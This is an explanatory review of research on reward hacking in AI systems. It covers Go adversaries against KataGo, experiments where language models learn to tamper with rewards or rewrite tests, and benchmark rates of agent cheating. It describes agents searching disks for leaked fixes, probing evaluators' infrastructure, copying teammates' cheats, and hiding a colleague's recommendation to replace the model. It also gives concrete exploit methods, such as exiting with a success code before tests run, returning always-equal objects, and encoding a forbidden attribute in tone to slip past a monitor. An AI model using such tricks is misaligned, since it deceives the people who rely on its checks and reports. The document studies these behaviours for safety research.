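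Some proxies do not make true reward rise and then fall. In some of their tests, Khalaf and colleagues found that true reward fell as soon as best-of-n began. In others, it fell or stayed flat for small and medium numbers of draws and then suddenly rose, so stopping at the first sign of decline would have missed the improvement.

### A search aimed at one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a search to find weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it explores possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this exploration in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

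The attacking program, or adversary, was a new network that played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't read or change the network's weights.

The first adversary needed 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It beat a version of KataGo that didn't explore continuations, by getting it to pass too early and lose on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this trick and trained again, using 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against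 KataGo at 4,096 visits but loses to human amateurs.

KataGo had played itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics chip without learning to handle these rings. Its training was a far larger search than the adversary's, but the goal was to find good moves against opponents like itself. So search strength can't be measured by computing alone, because a smaller search can find a flaw if it is aimed at the right target. Turner doubted that anyone could train an evaluator to withstand a planner of similar intelligence. Here the evaluator was KataGo's judgement of positions, and it failed against a planner that was much worse at Go.

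Stronger search helped the defender. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games, compared with 97% with less search. The adversary gained nothing from using more than 600 visits per move, since it already had a plan that worked. A Go expert on the team learned the plan by studying the adversary's games, then used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

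KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the new networks, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each. One figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research organization FAR.AI's summary of the same work. KataGo or its replacement used 65,536 visits per move in every case.

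| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | 27% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

All four of these adversaries used some form of the ring. The variations look minor to a person, but a network that had learned to stop one often failed against the next. Another adversary found a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

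The defences still made attacks harder. A fresh adversary won 81% of games against the network from the nine-round defence at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines the old and new network types. Tseng and colleagues describe the combined network as more robust than a similar-sized network of the old type, but still vulnerable to ring positions.

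### Gradual and sudden harm

In these experiments, a stronger search helped when the proxy was accurate for the high-scoring plans that the search reached, as with translations of a fixed length and the plane that had to survive without shooting. A stronger search can even remove errors that a weak one leaves in. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model of 100-word stories that misspells each word one time in ten. A sampled story will have about ten mistakes, while the most probable story has none.

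Where stronger search gave worse results, the plans it chose were mostly useless rather than ambitious. An empty translation, a parked car and a remark about tornadoes all fit Belrose and Pope's prediction that heavy optimization against a flawed evaluator produces nonsense. But these searches, like the one that steered the boat in CoastRunners, could do almost nothing outside their tasks, so their results are weak evidence about systems that can do more.

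Whether harm looks gradual depends partly on how researchers measure it. Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth because they average over many questions, but on a single question, the chosen answer changed abruptly from a sponge to a tornado. Translation quality also falls gradually as the beam widens, but the translations that become empty do so all at once. The traffic controller has a single policy, so there is nothing to average, and its change from merging to stopping looks abrupt.

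If the curve is smooth, people who run the same search on thousands of small tasks can see the first failures while most results are still good. People who train one system for one large task may get no early warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far each policy's actions differed from a trusted policy's. Each detector in their main comparison scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

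## Training experiments on what language models learn to find

Reinforcement learning can directly reward only what a system tries, so an exploit has to turn up before training can make it common. A language model might produce the exploit because human text describes similar tricks, or because training developed it in stages. If training only strengthens exploits that a model already produces now and then, developers could find most of them beforehand by sampling the model many times, but they would miss some if training can also build new ones.

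### From flattery to reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. An early task rewarded the model for flattering users' political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave the model a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

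The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those 45, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model that had not trained on the series never edited its reward in 100,000 trials, so its true rate was probably below one in 33,000. Training on the series therefore made a level 3 exploit far more likely without rewarding it.

This partly answers Turner, who saw no reason why a robot rewarded for binning rubbish would start pressing its own reward button. Rewarding minor cheating can make more serious cheating more likely, although the serious cheating stayed rare here. It could become more common if training then rewarded it. By the growth formula for reinforcement, doubling the odds of an exploit ten times would take it from one try in 730 to more than half of all tries.

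### Supplying the knowledge first

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a study that used real coding environments from the company's own training. They first taught their model about possible exploits, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it beforehand on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that discussed them. Two of these exploits are level 3. One exits the program with a success code before any test runs, and the other returns an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

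Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Their results show why the models had to be given a description of the exploits. Without one, the original models never used the exploits, so training had nothing to reward. After training on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them, the models used the exploits very occasionally.

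Both models from the Olmo family learned to cheat from the documents alone, while the two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family did not. The researchers also had to increase exploration during training, partly by sampling more attempts at each problem. The algorithms in most of these experiments compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce whatever the better ones did. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, so sampling more attempts raises the chance that one of them uses a rare exploit and is reinforced. When the prompt described the exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings.

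MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved outside those tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and faked agreement with their training. Researchers call this kind of spread from a narrow lesson emergent misalignment.

The replications agree only in part. In one test, an AI trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the assistant can frame a colleague. One of Golechha and colleagues' models did so in 65% of trials, but most of their other tests showed far lower rates, and the results varied between models. Framing a colleague to gain influence is closer to level 4 than anything the coding tasks rewarded. But the designers built the opportunity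 into the scenario, so the 65% isn't an estimate of how often a model would look for one.

Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and put hints about the exploits in the prompt. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time, and only in those runs did it become more misaligned on other tasks. When they also stated in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but the misalignment didn't spread.

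They then tried to teach the same attitude in advance, using 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, learned it faster, and ended up more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened an association the model already had between cheating and bad character. If so, what a model learns from an exploit depends partly on what it learned from human text about people who cheat.

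### Learning to cheat without hints

Some models find exploits without hints. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the answer and one with the test. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing its numbers or rewriting the test. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

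The researchers then trained the models that hadn't cheated on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They had kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. But most of those with seven or eight billion parameters learned to cheat within about 100 training steps, and one ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, never learned to cheat.

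The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. The model that cheated 96% of the time almost always replaced the test with one that passes everything, a trick that o4-mini had sometimes used. A smaller model that learned without examples changed the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could do. So a model can learn an exploit from reward alone, but a few bad examples made this much more likely.

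In a similar setting, *From Rebound to Remedy* tracks learning step by step. Two small models worked on coding problems and could rewrite the function that tested their answers, although nobody told them to. They did so in many of their attempts from the first training step. Most of these early rewrites failed because they still contained real checks, which the models' programs couldn't pass.

After about ten steps, both models started trying to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message. The same three phases appeared in all five runs of each model. By the end, one model cheated on 99.9% of new problems when it could and the other on 78.9%. The first could solve only 1.2% honestly, compared with 15.2% for a version trained without access to the tests.

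Here the idea of rewriting the tests came from the model's prior, but the model learned a version that worked only through training. It had to make just a small change, which was to write a test that checks nothing.

Other attempts to produce cheating have failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look. The researchers then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. When not told, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%. A test of ability alone would have missed this difference in how readily the models used exploits.

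### Whether training adds anything new

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning disagree about the closely related question of whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways to solve problems or makes them use old ones more reliably. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves one routing puzzle 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is the average, 16%. With 100 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first puzzle and has an 87% chance of solving the second, so its pass@100 is about 93%. Suppose training then raises its success rate on the first puzzle to 80% but lowers it to zero on the second. Its pass@1 rises to 40%, but its pass@100 falls to 50%, so someone who can check a hundred answers would do better with the original model.

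Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With one 32-billion-parameter model, the starting version was ahead by about nine percentage points on a set of mathematics problems at 128 attempts. The starting models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

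One objection is that a model might guess the right answer after enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest questions in one set. The untrained model had answered 25 of these correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's worked answers did expand what it could solve. The cheating that spread through o4-mini's examples fits this finding.

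The main reply is that most training runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) extended training in *ProRL* and argue that long training can solve problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes the *ProRL* training as continuing to improve the model over thousands of steps. *BroRL* (2025) reports that longer training eventually stalls, and that sampling more attempts per problem gets a stalled model improving again. But in *MATH-Beyond* (2025), three small trained models each solved fewer than 10% of problems chosen to be beyond their starting model. The paper attributes this to poor exploration rather than a fixed limit on what the models can learn.

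Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the clearest evidence that training can produce a new strategy. They trained a small model from scratch on puzzles that involved shortening a string of letters by applying one rule at a time. They then gave it strings too long to shorten this way within its output limit. On the two hardest groups of puzzles, it solved none in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step.

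The model still built the combined steps from moves it had learned in earlier training. The combined steps appeared reliably only if the model had practised shortening strings several times in a row. Practising the same moves as often, but mostly in isolation, didn't work. A pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, also learned to simplify logic circuits with combined steps that nobody had shown it.

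This experiment also contained a loophole. The reward depended on the final letter but not on whether each step obeyed the rules, so the model could have learned invalid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning kept these rare because it reinforces steps that are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. A simpler method, which trained the model to imitate successful attempts, taught it many invalid steps along with the valid ones. A loophole therefore lets an exploit spread only if the exploit leads to more reward than the honest methods the model is trying.

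Even if Yue and colleagues are right about most current training, their result is only limited reassurance about exploits. Each training run in *From Rebound to Remedy* produced 51,200 attempts. An exploit with a base rate of one in 10,000 would have a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in that many attempts, but only a 10% chance in a test with 1,024 samples. The exploit would count as "already in the model", but testers would probably not have seen it.

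### Exploits that take more than one step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied exploits in which an early step earns its reward only through a later one. In their main experiment at Google DeepMind, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. It gets one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for the share of tests its program passes. It can cheat by writing correct but very easy tests, such as ten with the same answer, and then a program that always gives that answer.

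In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforces the choice of tests. Farquhar and colleagues compared this with a short-horizon method called MONA, which trains each step only on that step's reward. This reward can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be, but not what happens later. Both methods received the same rewards.

After ordinary training, the model scored well on its own tests but badly on hidden ones. Compared with ordinary training, MONA led to lower scores on the model's own tests and better scores on the hidden ones. The model tried the exploit under both methods, but the exploit became common only under ordinary training. This difference was due entirely to what each method reinforced.

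A second experiment tested whether a model would learn to hide information from a monitor. The model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It summarized a Welsh woman's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English woman doubtfully, and the monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without knowing the nationality.

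Ordinary training first found a version of the exploit that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, and only later found a better version in which the two were coordinated. The cruder version led to the better one because it already raised the reward.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it detects a box going in. The agent can push in two boxes if it first parks one in front of the camera. Farquhar and colleagues used a method that computes the value of every possible position, which makes it close to an exhaustive search. The agent found the trick without a stepping stone when it planned far enough ahead. With a one-step horizon and good advice from an overseer, it pushed in a single box as intended, because blocking the camera brought no immediate benefit.

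MONA gives up good strategies that an overseer wouldn't recognize, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. It also doesn't stop exploits that need only one step, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program. When the researchers based the overseer's opinion on how a frozen copy of the model went on to perform, the loan-summary exploit came back.

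### Where the first attempt comes from

One run of the loan experiment shows how strongly a prior can limit the search. The researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention it, even though training developed a much subtler signal. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, so it rarely or never tried the behaviour that would have earned the extra reward.

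A model can learn something it doesn't find on its own if someone supplies the missing attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes mathematics problems on which a model fails every time and so learns nothing. A little guidance from a teacher produces some successes, which ordinary training can then build on. In the cheating experiments, the synthetic documents and o4-mini's few bad examples served the same purpose as the teacher's guidance.

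These results support a fairly simple account of how language models come to exploit their rewards. Training on text from humans or other models makes a model likely enough to try certain tricks, and reward then makes the successful ones common. A trick that takes several steps will usually spread only if an incomplete version already earns reward or if the model is fairly likely to propose all the steps at once. Training can also change what a model tends to try on later tasks, as Denison and colleagues found, so it may start a new task more likely to cheat than it was before any reinforcement learning.

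This is less alarming than an exhaustive search, which would have found the loophole in all of these environments. But this doesn't limit models to exploits that people have described. The puzzle-solving model combined familiar rules into steps it had never seen, and a model could presumably combine familiar ways of cheating too.

### What may not hold for the largest models

Most of these experiments used models with between three and 120 billion parameters, well behind the best systems of late 2026. The finding that models need to be given knowledge of exploits will probably be the first to stop holding as models improve. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models gamed simple test environments before any training on them. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and the much larger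 Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments. Both reliably learned to cheat, and both also cheated in environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Golechha and colleagues had failed to get the same GPT-OSS model to cheat after training on documents alone, so a negative result in one environment is weak evidence about another. Cheating also rose during some of OpenAI's own training runs, which are covered later.

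It is harder to predict whether cheating will spread to wider misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated reliably but did not show the egregious misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported. Golechha and colleagues speculate that larger models might show more of this misalignment because they may have a firmer sense of right and wrong.

The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found may also result from short training on small models. They left open whether much more training could exceed it, and called for methods that let a model interact with its environment over many turns. Developers now train agents this way, and each extra turn gives an agent another chance to detect what its evaluator checks.

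The need for partial success could also weaken, because a model that plans well can work out both halves of an exploit before it is rewarded for either. MONA would then remove the reward for the plan but not the model's ability to make it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model whose character inclines it to cheat might do so anyway.

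## Measured rates of cheating by language model agents

Researchers specially prepared most of the models in the training experiments, using hints, planted documents or flawed rewards. A more practical question is how often a finished model cheats when someone simply gives it work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a classifier labelled 6.0% as reward hacking and 6.6% as unauthorized access. Like the collections of surprising experiments, it can't show how often such things happen, because it leaves out uneventful runs. A test that counts every run gives a rate, though only for its own tasks.

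METR and Palisade Research published early tests of this kind in 2025. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes METR's finding of unusually high rates of cheating on a set of research engineering tasks, especially among OpenAI's models. Palisade told agents to win at chess against a powerful opponent, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, exploited the test set-up instead of playing normally. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted Palisade's test and added others. In these tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

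### Cheating when honest work would succeed

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested whether agents cheat on tasks they could finish honestly. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding damaged records. Each of 13 models attempted 40 single tasks and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. Cheating included reading answers left near the task, skipping required steps, inventing intermediate results and altering the scoring code, so the most extreme cases were level 3.

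The rates ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (95% confidence interval 10.0–18.5%). DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time (0.1–2.6%). It shares R1-Zero's architecture and early training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning alone may not explain the gap.

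*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first, mostly by reinforcement learning. The second model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks, which resemble what developers train on, and 43% in other tasks. Some of the increase came from greater ability, because the first models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to have a chance to cheat.

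Thaman also made a harder variant of each task, with more data, tighter limits and misleading inputs, but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder variants, compared with 12 on the originals. The table gives the rates for six of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
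| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models. Cheating also jumped once a chain reached five tasks. The fifth task is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses data the agent never sees.

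Most of this cheating was opportunistic. When Thaman restricted which files the agents could read, protected the scoring code and verified each step, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. An agent that considered every plan would have used another loophole if there was one. These agents mostly did the work instead, though they had only 15 minutes per task and no internet access.

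The true rates could be higher. Thaman's software flagged cheating automatically, and a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no cheating it had missed. But if 5% of the unflagged runs had contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would still have contained none about one time in 13.

### Searching for leaked answers

While looking for hard problems to train coding agents on, Gui (2026) noticed that models were searching projects' histories for the fixes that human programmers had later written. *Coding or Cheating?* studies this behavior using 20 tasks from three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). Gui ran nine models three times on each task, for 540 runs in all. The agents could read the code but not change it. Gui cut off the network and removed later versions from the projects' histories, so there was no answer to find, and counted any attempt to look for one as cheating.

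Nearly every model looked, though Gui doesn't give an overall rate and instead lists the tasks on which each model tried at least once in its three runs. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, two MiniMax models each tried on nine. Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried only on the same task, which was about a faulty build system and where inspecting installed software is a normal part of the job.

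The agents usually began honestly and started searching for an existing fix when they got stuck. They first looked for later versions of the code, then looked for deleted material in the project's storage, and finally searched the rest of the computer. The only two tasks on which no model searched were trivial edits, one of which corrected a badly formed email address. In one run on a hard Linux bug, the model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark whose builders might have left the fix behind. It searched the project's history, the network and the disk, found nothing, and then started writing a plan.

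The widest of these searches are at the low end of level 4, because they go beyond the project the agent was given. Listing the contents of a readable folder is much less extreme than breaking into another company's computers, but Gui points out that the same commands would reach private files and passwords on a programmer's own machine.

Gui calls the behaviour a shortcut that models learned from training environments that leaked their answers, not a sign of intelligence. Different models use similar sequences of commands and search even where there is nothing to find, which does look like habit. Gui also cites a report from Cursor, which makes coding software, that one leading model had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successful repairs. If training environments leaked as badly, reinforcement learning would have rewarded the search many times. But Gui couldn't observe how developers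 trained the models, and a skilled programmer who wanted the answer might think to look in the same places. Claude Opus 4.8's record shows only that a capable model needn't behave this way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found attempts to cheat in its security tests, where a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string of characters while following stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts an attempt as cheating if the model broke those rules or went outside the task. A language model reviewed the transcripts, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds because this review may have missed some cases.

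All five models cheated in some runs. According to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety assessment report"), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%). The report gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With samples of this size, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot.

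Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that weren't the target and probing the test software for the answer. The most extreme case came from a task that AISI had misconfigured, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, which is an attempt at level 4. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

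### How a teammate's cheating spreads

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them sessions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing special code to pass them, and told agents that couldn't finish to stop and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. Cheating agents usually returned the wrong answer for that one input, which is level 2, whereas rewriting the test would be level 3.

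Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the shared record contained only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in each case.

Part of the effect came from the sign that the system would accept a cheat. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who didn't see the sentence. When Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat and added that an audit had reversed the decision, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat, so they were also learning a method. Like the worked examples in the training experiments, the teammate's code showed them a cheat that few would have tried on their own.

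A chat warning from an honest agent prevented cheating much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the record showed it as accepted.

The evidence on how far cheating spreads is mixed. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, when agents had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation, they cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time. The rate was 32% for agents that hadn't seen an accepted cheat, and 39% when a fresh agent took over using only the first agent's notes.

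Other models also cheated more after seeing a single accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra, which had cheated 17% of the time, reached 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found ways to get false proofs past the automatic checker, which is level 3. The platform stored every accepted proof in a shared library, and other agents looking for good techniques there found the false proofs. The group soon had accepted proofs for all 34 remaining problems.

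A shared record makes a group of agents search more like evolution than like separate random samples, because it keeps work that scored well and passes it on. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of discovering an exploit. If they work separately, on average one will use it. If they share their accepted work, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it, and then most of the group may copy it.

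### Self-preservation and serious harm

None of these tests gave an agent a realistic way to gain large-scale power, so they provide no evidence for or against level 5. A few studies have tested milder versions of the drives that Omohundro predicted. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' eight settings, a model sorts a user's email, including a message from a colleague who recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. The researchers measured how much more often the model told the user to ignore this message than a similar one about replacing a different product.

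Hiding the message protects the model's position, but the model may do it without any wish to survive. A model that had learned to get good ratings might also hide evidence that a rival was better. This setting wasn't among the three with the highest average rates. Those were an easy coding task, a multiple-choice test that revealed which wrong answer would score well, and a sales job in which the model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

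*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* used invented scenarios in which scoring well required serious harm. Before any special training, a model cheated successfully in 28% of them, and in 23% of those where it also had to evade oversight. These rates are high, but the scenarios were synthetic and similar in structure, and each was built around an opportunity to cheat. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers to search for serious misconduct. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

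*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that simple changes to a prompt altered the results, and concluded that such evaluations are noisy and easy to game. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit that each setting offered, cheating almost disappeared in the sales job but fell much less in the coding tasks. They note that developers couldn't write such precise prohibitions in practice, because nobody knows all the exploits in advance. Arbital described the same difficulty in its example of an AI that switches from one forbidden drug to the next.

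Instructions not to cheat can also increase cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0% of impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and on 31.6% when the prompt discouraged cheating. For the newer Claude Mythos Preview, the same kind of prompt lowered the rate from 13.3% to 3.8%.

### Lower rates in the newest models

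The strongest evidence that developers can reduce cheating comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, so the test extends to at least level 3. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

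The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
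| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available and has the lowest cheating rate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better planners inevitably cheat more. This result fits AISI's conclusion that training matters more than ability. In Anthropic's tests on impossible coding problems, the cheating rate fell from 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 37.5% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rate fell from 37.5% to 20.0% between the same two models.

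Low averages still leave some risk. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%, but a company whose work resembled that scenario would see far more cheating. Even at 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 runs is 55%. AISI also warns that the consequences could get worse even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

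### Why the same model gets different rates

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments but cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of AISI's security tests and on 37.5% of Anthropic's impossible coding problems. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the tasks it is given, and none of these figures is an estimate of how often either model cheats in everyday work.

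Some of the variation comes from disagreement about what counts as cheating. Vaid could judge agents against an explicit rule, while Gui had to decide when an engineer's normal curiosity becomes cheating. When AISI asked models about their own attempts, the models said less than half the time that their actions had been wrong. Sometimes a model had apparently misunderstood what the task allowed, but in other cases it had considered whether an action would be cheating and then gone ahead. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids some of these disputes by planting exploits that software can detect reliably, but it can only plant exploits that somebody has already thought of.

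A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but the researchers could see only part of most models' reasoning. They also cite work by Anthropic in which suppressing awareness of being tested made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some scenarios, which would mean that tests understate the problem. Gui's example shows the opposite effect, since the model searched for a leaked answer partly because it suspected that the task came from a benchmark. An agent fixing a company's private software would have less reason to expect that the solution already existed.

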